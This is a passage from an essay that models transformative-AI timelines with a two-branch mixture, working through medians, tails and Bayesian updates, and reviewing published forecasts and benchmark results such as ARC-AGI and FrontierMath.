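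Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried one of the questions with different software and failed in nearly all the same ways, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one company's model. Newer models may already do better. Anthropic has compared its models' choices at decision points in research with those of its staff. According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, an early version of its Mythos model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. But choosing the next step is easier than noticing, after several days, that the whole project has gone wrong.

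The agents in the Kirgis and colleagues experiment were weakest at the skills that matter most for finding a missing insight, such as recognising a dead end and knowing when they have really solved a problem. They were strong at the engineering that follows a discovery. AI may therefore shorten the lag after an idea by more than it shortens the wait for it. With a starting hazard of 1/15 a year, the chance of transformative AI within ten years would be:

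| Hazard after year four | 5-year lag | 2-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 28% | 41% |
| 1.5 times as high | 31% | 49% |
| 3 times as high | 37% | 66% |

AI help that begins in year four makes little difference with a five-year lag, because only ideas from the first five years count, but it matters much more with a two-year lag. The evidence from 2026 fits a modest speed-up and a shorter lag better than a tripling. A modest speed-up with the shorter lag would put B at about 49% by year ten. Someone who doubts that AI can help find the insight, but expects it to help with the engineering, would say 41%. The two-year lag is a guess, because nobody has yet seen AI agents turn a new paradigm into a product.

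## Combining the branches into medians, tails and a chance of never

A forecaster combines the curves for the two branches into a single forecast with the two-branch formula, F(t) = w·A(t) + (1 − w)·B(t), where w is the probability that current methods are enough. The choice of w affects some parts of the combined curve much more than others.

Suppose that if current methods are enough, transformative AI has a constant hazard rate and a median wait of five years. If an insight is missing, there is a 10% chance that transformative AI never arrives. Otherwise it again has a constant hazard rate, but the median wait is 25 years. The two curves are:

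A(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/5)

B(t) = 0.9 × [1 − 2^(−t/25)]

With w at 80%, the median is 6.4 years. By then, the probability of arrival is 58.8% in branch A and 14.6% in branch B, so the combined probability is 0.8 × 58.8% + 0.2 × 14.6% = 50%. The probability that transformative AI never arrives is 10% of 1 − w.

| w | Median wait (years) | 90th percentile (years) | Never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 | 17 | 0% |
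| 95% | 5.3 | 19 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 5.6 | 22 | 1% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 33 | 2% |
| 70% | 7.4 | 49 | 3% |
| 50% | 10.6 | 79 | 5% |
| 20% | 20.5 | 129 | 8% |
| 0% | 29.2 | None | 10% |

Lowering w from 95% to 80% adds about a year to the median and 14 years to the 90th percentile. In the last row, the curve approaches 90% but never reaches it, so there is no 90th percentile.

### Why the tail moves first

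At the median date, half of all possible worlds don't yet have transformative AI. If w is 95%, worlds that still need a new insight are at most 5% of the total, so current methods will eventually work in nearly all of that half. At the 90th percentile, only a tenth of worlds don't yet have transformative AI, and those that still need a new insight make up a much larger share of them. That share is about a third when w is 95% and more than nine-tenths when w is 80%.

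The 90th percentile therefore starts to move quickly once 1 − w passes 10%, because the missing-insight branch alone can then hold F below 90%. When w is 80% and current methods have succeeded in almost all the cases where they can, F reaches 90% at about the time B reaches 50%, so the forecast's 90th percentile is roughly the median of the missing-insight branch. That median is 29 years. The 90th percentile in the table is slightly later, at 33 years, because in a few cases current methods take longer than 29 years to succeed.

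The corresponding threshold for the median is a w of 50%. Near the top of the table, each percentage point cut from w delays the median by about three weeks and the 90th percentile by about five months. At a w of 50%, each point delays the median by 11 weeks and the 90th percentile by nearly a year and a half.

In this example the median changes gradually with w, because researchers might find the missing insight at any time. It jumps when there is a long gap between the branches. Suppose, as Cotra did for the case where no anchor is enough, that nobody could find a missing insight this century. The median would then be the year when A reaches 0.5/w, which is 7 years away with w at 80%, 13 years with w at 60% and 28 years with w at 51%. With w at 50% or below, there would be no median before 2100. Two people who put w at 51% and 49% would therefore publish very different medians despite agreeing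 about almost everything.

The tail also depends on the chance that researchers never find the insight. With w at 80%, raising that chance from 10% to 30% moves the median only from 6.4 to 6.5 years, but it moves the 90th percentile from 33 to 46. If the chance is 50%, there is no 90th percentile for any w of 80% or less.

### If the insight would come quickly

Now suppose that the median wait in the missing-insight branch is ten years instead of 25, with the same 10% chance of never.

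| w | Median, slow insight | Median, quick insight | 90th percentile, slow insight | 90th percentile, quick insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.3 | 5.2 | 19 | 18 |
| 80% | 6.4 | 5.8 | 33 | 22 |
| 50% | 10.6 | 7.4 | 79 | 33 |
| 20% | 20.5 | 9.7 | 129 | 52 |

Lowering w from 95% to 50% now adds about two years to the median instead of five, and about 16 years to the 90th percentile instead of 60. Someone who expects a quick fix can be quite unsure about w without it mattering much. The total probability that transformative AI never arrives is the same as before, since it depends only on w and the chance of never.

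After ten years, B is 22% in the slow version and 45% in the quick version. The earlier estimates of 41% and 49%, which assumed a two-year lag after the idea, are close to the quick version. A five-year lag gave values about midway between the slow and quick versions. So the time engineers would need to exploit a new idea can matter as much to the tail as w does.

### Medians that assume arrival

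Published forecasts rarely include a value for w, and many omit the part of the curve where w matters most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of the institute's expert panel. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

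The experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that this will happen. If it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Multiplying by 0.8 removes the assumption and lowers the experts' chances to 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the medians of separate answers. A straight line between the last two points puts the unconditional median at about 2057, seven years later than the date people will quote. The 90th percentile falls after 2100 or doesn't exist. In the worked example with w at 50%, assuming that transformative AI arrives moves the median only from 10.6 to 9.7 years, but it moves the 90th percentile from 79 years to 56.

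The experts' curve closely resembles the example's slow branch, B, on its own. Starting in 2026, B reaches 27% by 2039, 44% by 2050, 59% by 2065 and 78% by 2100. The experts may still think that current methods will pass the test, only slowly, because it demands the standard of a very good professional in every desk job at a reasonable price, so their curve doesn't imply that they put w near zero. The remaining 20% covers AGI after 2100, no AGI at all, and AGI that most of the panel refuses to recognise.

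Other forecasts give no dates beyond the median. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Metaculus forecasters in February 2026 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, or roughly three and seven years ahead. In the worked example, the wait for a 25% chance is 42% of the median wait if w is 100% and 36% if w is 50%. Rounding the dates to whole years is enough to hide that difference, so these two dates are compatible with almost any w. Only the part of the curve after the median could narrow it down.

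### What a long tail can contain

With a constant hazard rate, the 90th percentile wait is always 3.3 times the median. In the worked example, the ratio rises to 3.6 when w is 95%, 5.2 when it is 80% and 7.5 when it is 50%, so a reader might try to infer a forecaster's w from the ratio.

Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with a strong record on geopolitical and technological questions, forecast when an AI could pass for a well-informed person with access to experts while being questioned by judges trying to unmask it. The eight participants met in January 2023 and on average gave a 10% chance by 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164. The last two dates are 18 and 141 years from January 2023, an unusually high ratio of almost eight. A naive reading of this ratio would put w at about 50%.

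But the 2164 figure is fragile because it averages the dates of only six of the eight people. The other two had no 90th percentile, since both put the chance of AGI ever arriving between 80% and 90%. Leaving them out makes the group look more confident of eventual arrival than it was.

When Atkinson added the forecast to a review of AI timelines, he pooled the same numbers differently. He fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's numbers and then combined the odds. His median was 2043, two years later than the group's, but his 90th percentile was 2104, 60 years earlier than the group's. A gamma distribution gives the event a 100% chance of happening eventually, so this method removes any chance of never before the pooling begins.

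The participants' forecasts also differed a lot. One had a median of 2037 and a 90th percentile of 2075, which is 3.7 times as far away as the median and close to what a constant hazard rate would give. Another had the same median but a 90th percentile of 2250, which implies a yearly chance of nearly 6% up to 2030, falling to about 0.5% after 2100. A mixture produces this kind of fall when the fast branch's probability is used up and only a very slow branch is left.

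The slow part of a forecast need not reflect a missing insight, though. The two participants without a 90th percentile attributed their probability that AGI never arrives to catastrophes. One cited disasters from which humanity could not recover. The other cited existential risks apart from misaligned AI, and noted that these grow as armies and governments use more advanced systems, for example in nuclear command. A catastrophe that prevents AGI has no bearing on whether language models are good enough.

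War also affects near-term forecasts. Samotsvety noted that the chance of AGI by 2030 would be roughly a fifth higher if China did not blockade or invade Taiwan.

Some of the group gave substantial weight to simple priors for the date of AGI that use no information about the technology. One is Laplace's law, under which something that hasn't happened in n years of trying has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next year. With 67 years of failure, from 1956 to the end of 2022, that chance is 1.4%, the median wait is 68 years and the 90th percentile is 612 years. If a forecaster gave this prior a weight of 30% and otherwise expected AGI fairly soon, their 90th percentile would be about 136 years away, close to the group's 141.

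Weight on a prior of this kind covers more than 1 − w does, because it reflects distrust of every detailed argument about AI timelines, including arguments that an insight is missing and would take 20 years to find. Epoch AI found the same split in its review of forecasting models, where models based on such outside views gave later dates than models based on how AI works.

Other doubts can easily be mistaken for doubt about methods, as we can see by adding one complication at a time to the worked example with w at 95%.

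| w | Added complication | Median (years) | 90th percentile (years) | Never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 5.3 | 19 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 5% chance of a catastrophe that prevents arrival in either branch | 5.7 | 26 | 5.5% |
| 95% | 10% chance that regulation delays both branches by 20 years | 6.2 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 95% | Investment slows, halving the hazard rate of current methods after year five | 5.6 | 31 | 0.5% |
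| 80% | None | 6.4 | 33 | 2% |

The slowdown in investment leaves w, the probability that current methods are enough, at 95%, but it produces nearly the same tail as cutting w to 80%. A reader can't work out w from the median and 90th percentile alone. In this example, a catastrophe that can happen in either branch raises the probability that transformative AI never arrives far more than any plausible doubt about methods does.

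Cotra's 2020 report did not try to model outside events that would halt AI research, so its tail comes from doubt about methods and about how long training will take to become affordable. A reader of her later update thought this was a serious omission. He argued that governments could easily control chip factories, which cost billions and are hard to hide, and that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that had assumed no such delay would look bad in hindsight.

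Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey were also asked to assume that science continues without disruption, so their median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task should exclude the possibility of a major war. The tail is still hard to interpret, because their median for automating every occupation was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so much of the 69-year difference probably comes from the wording, or from jobs that people would want a human to do.

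### Disagreement as a reason for a broad curve

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that almost everyone should have a broad distribution over dates, whichever technical arguments they find persuasive. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree too much to justify a narrow one. To hold a narrow forecast, you would have to be nearly certain that you see things more clearly than your peers, even though they see more clearly about half the time. His second reason is that many experts have broad distributions themselves.

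Ord uses Kokotajlo as an example because people think of him as a leading believer in early dates. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, Kokotajlo's most likely single year is 2028 and his median is 2030. His 10th percentile is 2027 and his 90th is after 2050. Ord thinks a policymaker who heard "four years" would take it to mean three to five, and would miss the one-in-five chance that the date falls outside even the much wider range between those percentiles.

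Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. His 90th percentile is therefore about eight times as far away as his median, a ratio similar to Samotsvety's.

He suggests that averaging the curves of experts who disagree is a reasonable approach. In the worked example, suppose three people accept the same A and B but put w at 95%, 80% and 50%. Averaging their curves gives exactly the forecast of someone with w at 75%. Its median is 6.9 years and its 90th percentile is 41 years, eight years later than the middle person's. Those eight years are due entirely to the person who put w at 50%.

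Disagreement of this size is normal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all questions, roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If that held for the date of AGI, the standard deviation of the pooled distribution would be about 1.4 times that of a typical expert's distribution.

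One commenter on Ord's essay, who put a 50% chance on full automation of AI research within five years, accepted part of this. The commenter thought that giving weight to other people's views would make their own distribution a bit wider and its median later, but would also raise the chance of very early arrival, so it wouldn't change much in practice. That seems right for someone who has studied the arguments closely. For everyone else, Ord makes a strong case for a broad distribution, but it tells us little about w. His scenario for AI arriving in 2035 or later includes new core technologies, a burst investment bubble, an invasion of Taiwan and a public that wants regulation, and only the first has much to do with whether today's methods are enough.

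### The drop after 2040

When a forecast combines a fast branch and a slow one, the yearly chance of arrival (the hazard rate) falls over time, as it does in Halstead's forecast, because each year without transformative AI makes the slow branch more likely. In the worked example with w at 80%, the hazard rate starts at about 12% a year, is under 6% after 20 years without transformative AI, and is about 3.5% after 30 years.

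Readers of Cotra's 2022 update argued about how sharp such a fall can reasonably be. She gave transformative AI a probability of about 10% by 2026, 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The last column gives the chance per year, assuming transformative AI hasn't arrived yet.

| Period | Percentage points per year | Yearly chance if not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2030 | 1.25 | 1.4% |
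| 2030–2036 | 3.3 | 4.4% |
| 2036–2040 | 3.75 | 6.3% |
| 2040–2050 | 1 | 2.2% |

One commenter called the fall from 3.75 percentage points a year to 1 "a surprisingly steep drop-off". If 2040 came without transformative AI, Cotra's numbers would imply only a 20% chance of it in the following decade, and this commenter expected to put the chance much higher. Others objected to the dip between 2026 and 2030, and proposed lowering the 2026 figure to 5% or moving the 10% to about 2028. Cotra had called her numbers rough and likely to change.

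She replied that the drop might not be a bad sign. Spending on training was rising quickly because it had started from a low level, and there was some chance that transformative AI would arrive during the boom. If it didn't, companies would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training by the 2040s or 2050s and would struggle to keep increasing that amount. The probability would then grow more slowly because the inputs were growing more slowly. She said she wasn't sure exactly how this would work out.

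Her update gives a second reason for the slow rise at the end. If she were wrong about most of the models that made her expect transformative AI fairly soon, she would fall back on simple priors, and her probability would climb very slowly from 60% to 75%. This is effectively a slow branch, and 2.2% a year is a reasonable rate for one.

Neither reason accounts for a sharp bend in 2040. Sorting between branches is gradual, so a fast branch that is still adding more than three points a year in 2039 can't have nothing left to add in 2041. Only a sudden change in the inputs could bend the curve that sharply. The commenter who complained about the drop agreed that growth in spending must slow at some point, but pointed out that Cotra would have to be quite sure it slowed right around 2040, because uncertainty about the date would smooth the curve.

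Suppose the yearly chance of transformative AI stays at 6.3% until spending slows and is 2.2% afterwards, and that the slowdown is equally likely to come at any time in the 2040s. The correction then raises the probability of transformative AI by 2050 from Cotra's 60% to about 68%. If the slowdown came only after 2050, the probability would be 74%. Her median of 2040 is the same in all three cases.

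## Raising the probability when scaled-up systems succeed

A forecaster who has chosen a value of w, the probability that current methods are enough, should revise it as companies train larger systems and publish the results. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1, and each new result multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(result if current methods are enough) / P(result if an insight is missing)

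Suppose a new model passes a difficult test. The forecaster had given this a 90% chance if current methods are enough and a 60% chance if an insight is missing, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The odds rise from 4:1 to 6:1, and w rises from 80% to about 86%.

A failure would have moved w much further. It had a 10% chance if current methods are enough and a 40% chance if they aren't, so it would have cut the odds by a factor of four, from 4:1 to 1:1, and lowered w from 80% to 50%. The forecaster gave a pass an 84% chance, and the values of w after a pass and after a failure, weighted by their probabilities, average to the original 80%. A forecaster who confidently expects the next model to succeed therefore can't raise w by much when it does.

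The 60% is high because even methods that will eventually stall improve first. An example is a series of ten tests of increasing difficulty between today's systems and transformative AI. If current methods are enough, they pass all ten, but if an insight is missing, progress is equally likely to stop before any one of them.

| Tests passed | Likelihood ratio so far | w, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
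| 1 | 1.1 | 82% |
| 5 | 2 | 89% |
| 8 | 5 | 95% |
| 9 | 10 | 98% |

The first five successes together raise w, the probability that current methods are enough, by only nine percentage points. Later successes raise it more, but the size of each increase depends on the total number of tests, which nobody knows. A believer and a sceptic might both start with w at 80%. The believer, who thinks that systems have passed eight out of ten tests, should raise it to 95%, while the sceptic, who thinks they have passed eight out of a hundred, should raise it only to 81%.

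Forecasters can also easily count one success several times. If a model passes three tests, each with a ratio of 1.5, multiplying the ratios raises w from 80% to 93%. But the three passes come from one training run, and a model that passes the first test will probably pass the others even if an insight is missing, so w should stay close to 86%, its value after one pass.

### Cotra's revision in 2022

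In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She calculated that the second change multiplies the odds by about three, which implies that what she had seen and thought about since 2020 was three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Her probability for 2050 rose from 50% to 60%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

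These factors apply to dates, and little of the change came from a higher w. Her 2020 model had assumed an 80% chance that 2020 methods would work with a large but not astronomical amount of computation. Deep learning could have stalled over the next two years but didn't. She had already expected this, so she became only modestly more confident.

The most important reason was that she had lowered the bar from automating nearly all remote work to automating most of the work of AI research. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that made the field ten times faster would cut that to one year. This argument is reasonable, but it means that part of the threefold rise in the odds comes from switching to an easier claim rather than from evidence for the harder one.

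The lower bar also made short-horizon training more plausible to her. She decided that the first transformative models might not need to learn new skills efficiently, because programming models trained on short, familiar tasks could speed up AI research first. She made this change even though she had seen little evidence since 2020 that it was getting cheaper to train models to learn that way.

She also added a "GPT-N" anchor, which assumes that training takes about as much computation as scaling up a language model to roughly the size of a brain. This is about 32 times less computation than her original short-horizon anchor needs, because that anchor had an average horizon of about 32 seconds, while a language model's is about one second. The new anchor allows for reinforcement learning after the original training, provided that it needs far less data. That assumption has looked less safe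 since companies began to scale up reinforcement learning in 2024.

Several smaller changes moved Cotra's estimate in the same direction. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten, and she now expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in research. Some benchmark scores had also risen faster than forecasters predicted. One reader pointed out that the fastest gains, on the tests MATH and MMLU, came from fairly simple and mostly familiar techniques combined with massive computation. This kind of success bears most directly on w, though Cotra was unsure how much weight to give it.

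Cotra thought the reasons for expecting a later date were much weaker. She had assumed that a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data, but the Chinchilla study of 2022 found that it should have ten times. A reader found it odd that a discovery about training models more efficiently should push the date back, when companies could still use the old method. It did so because Cotra had fixed the size of the network by comparison with the brain, so more data per parameter meant more training compute. If she had fixed a level of performance instead, the same discovery would have reduced the compute needed.

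She was also surprised, a few months before ChatGPT came out, that companies hadn't found more commercial uses for language models, and took this as a sign that the models were less impressive than they seemed. Another reader suspected that large companies were holding their models back for fear of a scandal.

Cotra worried that bias might have led her to revise her numbers too little, because a large change would make her earlier work look bad, or too much, because most of her friends already believed in short timelines and her career choices looked better if they were right. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten found it a little suspicious when forecasters' revisions follow the general mood, but noted that Cotra's came before the release of ChatGPT, which changed the mood most.

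### After GPT-4 and the first reasoning models

Forecast dates in the AI Impacts survey moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 may have contributed, but dates can move almost as far for other reasons. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Tom Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model moved its median from 2053 to 2043 by adding a term for AI that speeds up its own development. That revision didn't require a new test result or a change in w.

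The next large round of revisions followed OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 in September 2024 and o3 that December. Between autumn 2024 and January 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind went from saying that AGI could come in as little as ten years to saying that it was probably three to five years away. A year later, he still leaned towards thinking that AGI needs one or two more big innovations. His date moved at least five years earlier while his w, judging by his statements, stayed below 50%. This is consistent if he expects the innovations soon.

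In a later comment, Cotra gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had given about 5% and 10% for those dates, so the odds rose roughly six-fold for the earlier date and eight- to ten-fold for the later one. Both increases exaggerate how much she changed her mind, because the new figures are for a substantially weaker milestone. A smaller error partly offsets this, because the 2020 model estimated when somebody could afford the training, and building the system would take longer.

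Some revisions moved the date later. One forecaster who worked on the AI 2027 scenario had a median for AGI of 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025 and 2033 in July 2025. High scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, contributed to the first estimate. The next two estimates changed mostly because of new versions of the forecaster's own forecasting model and corrections to it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research moved his estimate later after GPT-5 and earlier again in 2026.

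### Tests that scaling was supposed to fail

A success is stronger evidence when sceptics have said in advance that it won't happen. François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, made a clear prediction of this kind in a keynote in August 2024. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarises his argument that language models could not scale to AGI and that brittle fixes explained their apparent progress on some of their weaknesses.

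In his first test, ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People find this easy. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that language models grew 50,000-fold in scale during this period of little progress. Then o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

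In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called o3's score a genuine breakthrough that fixed a fundamental limitation of language models, their inability to recombine what they know for a new task. But he didn't credit scaling. He argued that more computation could not have got GPT-4 to these scores, and that "further progress is about new ideas". OpenAI had not published the details, but he guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought while it answers. So he changed his assessment of the newest systems but not his view of scaling, and the post gives no new date or probability for AGI. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

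ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said the tests expose gaps "that do not spontaneously emerge from 'scaling up'" (quoted in Willison, 2025). At launch, plain language models scored 0% and public reasoning systems scored in single digits. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score below 30% even with a lot of computation. By the end of the year, ARC Prize (2025) had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the best scores have since reached about 95%.

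New techniques account for much of this rise. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the refinement loop as the theme of the year. In such a loop, a program proposes a solution, checks it against the example pairs, and uses the errors to improve the next attempt. The company Poetiq put one around Gemini 3 Pro, which raised its score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to $31. A network with 7 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 8% by repeatedly improving its own answer. The underlying models also improved, but ARC Prize suspects that some of their gains came from familiarity with the puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' colour code correctly in its reasoning, though its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

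In ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. ARC Prize again expected that AI would need new ideas. It also predicted that even when an AI solved a game, it might need far more actions than a person, because it would learn less from each one. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September using the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% under the same conditions. Astra scored 99.9% in a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for keeping hidden reasoning between moves and compressing long histories. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, so the specific prediction failed.

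It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from scale. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one. Better memory management can therefore explain the gap between the two headline scores, but not the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in the standard harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's gains to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, without separating their effects.

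While playing, Astra took notes in a compact algebraic shorthand it had invented for the objects, rules and plans in each game. Someone who thinks intelligence needs symbols can cite this as support, but OpenAI's engineers apparently didn't have to build the symbols in by hand. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games are small, predictable worlds with fixed goals.

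The critics made no such specific prediction about FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from professional mathematicians. It is meant to be extremely hard, whatever the reason a model might fail. Wolf (2025) reports in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that the best score in July 2025 was 6.3%. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in 2026. OpenAI reports a score of 98% for Astra.

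The last score is not strictly comparable with the others because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven in June 2026 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). OpenAI funded the benchmark and has seen more than half of the Tier 4 problems with their solutions. That doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 55% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

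Here too, the results reflect both scale and technique, since the record-setting models used reasoning training and many had tools. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, which pooled many attempts from 2025, 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other system had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs. Success on Tier 4 also has not carried over to the hardest open questions. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Astra solved 3% of 68 unsolved problems, or about two, with a budget of $300 per problem.

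The mathematics results should probably raise w less than the ARC-AGI-3 result does. A computer can check many mathematical answers, and by late 2025 even ARC Prize thought that existing reasoning systems could reliably master tasks with checkable answers if the underlying model knew the subject. A forecaster who gave saturation a 95% chance if current methods are enough and an 80% chance if they aren't would raise w from 80% to 83%. The makers of ARC-AGI-3 expected a lasting gap in efficiency in unfamiliar games, so 70% and 30% might have been reasonable chances for Astra's result. Those chances would raise w from 80% to 90%, if Astra's methods count as current ones.

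### Refinement or a new method

That proviso can reverse an update. ARC Prize puts the invention of reasoning systems on par with that of language models, and treats o1 as a step beyond pure deep learning. Scott Alexander sees the same change as a kink in the trend, too small to count as a new paradigm. Cotra's view in 2022 was closer to Alexander's. She expected transformative AI to use search, as the Go program AlphaGo does, and to look things up in stored text, though some people wouldn't call such systems pure deep learning.

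Suppose a forecaster put w at 80% at the end of 2023 and then saw o3's score on ARC-AGI-1. If reasoning training is an ordinary refinement of current methods, the score is a success for those methods, and a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises w to 86%.

If reasoning training is a new method, the methods of 2023 failed this test. An enormous increase in scale raised the score by five points, and a different technique then raised it by 70 more. Suppose the forecaster gives this result a 30% chance if the methods of 2023 are enough for transformative AI, and a 60% chance if they aren't. The ratio of these chances is one half, so the odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and w falls to 67%.

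But this forecaster has also learned that big ideas can arrive quickly. By the earlier formula, the median wait for another advance as big as the transformer is nine years if the transformer is the only past advance counted, and less than four if reasoning models count as a second. So B, the chance that transformative AI arrives in time if an insight is missing, should rise. The last row of the table applies the two-branch formula to the earlier values for year ten (A = 60%, B = 30%), which gave 54% before o3.

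| | Ordinary refinement | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| w after o3 | 86% | 67% |
| B by year ten | 30% | 45% |
| Transformative AI by year ten | 56% | 55% |

The two values of w are 19 points apart, but the forecasts for year ten are nearly the same. A forecaster who lowered w but left B at 30% would get 50% for year ten, and would be treating the invention of reasoning models as a reason to expect transformative AI later. Reactions to o3 on the Effective Altruism Forum show how the two effects can occur separately. One commenter had thought there was a significant chance that AGI was impossible this century, but now found a 100-year wait much less plausible. Another suggested that Chollet could still be right that language models won't simply scale to AGI, but that critics might say he exaggerated how far away the necessary new ideas were.

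Even if o3 is read as a refinement of current methods, its success doesn't mean those methods will produce transformative AI quickly. Some analysts argue that most of the gain from reasoning training comes from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them. o3 gained an extra 12 points on ARC-AGI-1, but the cost per puzzle rose from $26 to $4,560. If progress continues mainly in this way, w can rise while the date at which AI becomes cheap enough to transform the economy gets later.

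The classification also affects later updates. By 2026 every leading chatbot used reasoning training, so people who now say "current methods" usually include it. If a forecaster adds each discovery to the definition of current methods and then counts its successes as evidence that current methods are enough, w will rise every year, even if the methods known at the start of each year always fall short. Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by counting every system that succeeds as a new idea, so that their prediction that AI needs new ideas can't fail. Chollet's prediction that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 was better because anyone could check it.

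A forecaster can avoid the problem by attaching a date to the methods. A later discovery can lower the probability that the methods of December 2023 are enough, while raising the probability that today's methods are enough above any value the first probability ever had.

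## Lowering the probability when capabilities stay missing

If current methods are enough for transformative AI, the list of things language models can't do should get shorter as the models grow. A weakness that persists is a reason to lower w. After OpenAI's first reasoning models came out, many people expected transformative AI soon, but in the second half of 2025 they moved their forecasts to later dates than they had given before the release, as Rob Wiblin recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026). According to 80,000 Hours, people in the industry had hoped that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code would also improve performance on messier work, and the excitement faded when the gains seemed narrower.

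Sceptics say that language models don't learn on the job, have no long-term memory, need too many examples and can't reason reliably about unfamiliar problems. Their opponents reply that engineers can work around these gaps, that scale will close them, or that AI can automate AI research even if they remain.

### Learning on the job

Patel had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help him write essays. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he rated them five out of ten at these tasks and said the experience had lengthened his timelines. His main complaint was that they didn't improve as he worked with them. A human editor learns his preferences over months, while a model picks up some of them during a session and loses them when it ends. He compared writing better prompts to teaching the saxophone by sending each student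 away at the first mistake and handing the next one a page of notes. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

Patel still gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job through experience as easily as a person does. He saw no obvious way to build this into current models, but pointed out that the first GPT had appeared only seven years earlier. In the two-branch formula, he had a low w for language models and a high B. In December 2025 he expected companies to release something they called continual learning within a year, but to need another five to ten years to match people at it. He expected AGI in the next decade or two. Neither essay updates his 2023 estimate of 70% for scaling.

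Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, made a similar complaint to Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He suggested that people distil the day's experience into their brains while they sleep, whereas a model starts from the same point every time. He thought fixing this and other deficits would take about a decade, an estimate based on intuition from some 15 years of watching predictions in the field. He also guessed that AI in ten years would still be a giant neural network trained in the usual way, so his doubts concern today's language models rather than deep learning.

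Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure such gaps in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. They divide that thinking into ten abilities worth ten points each.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
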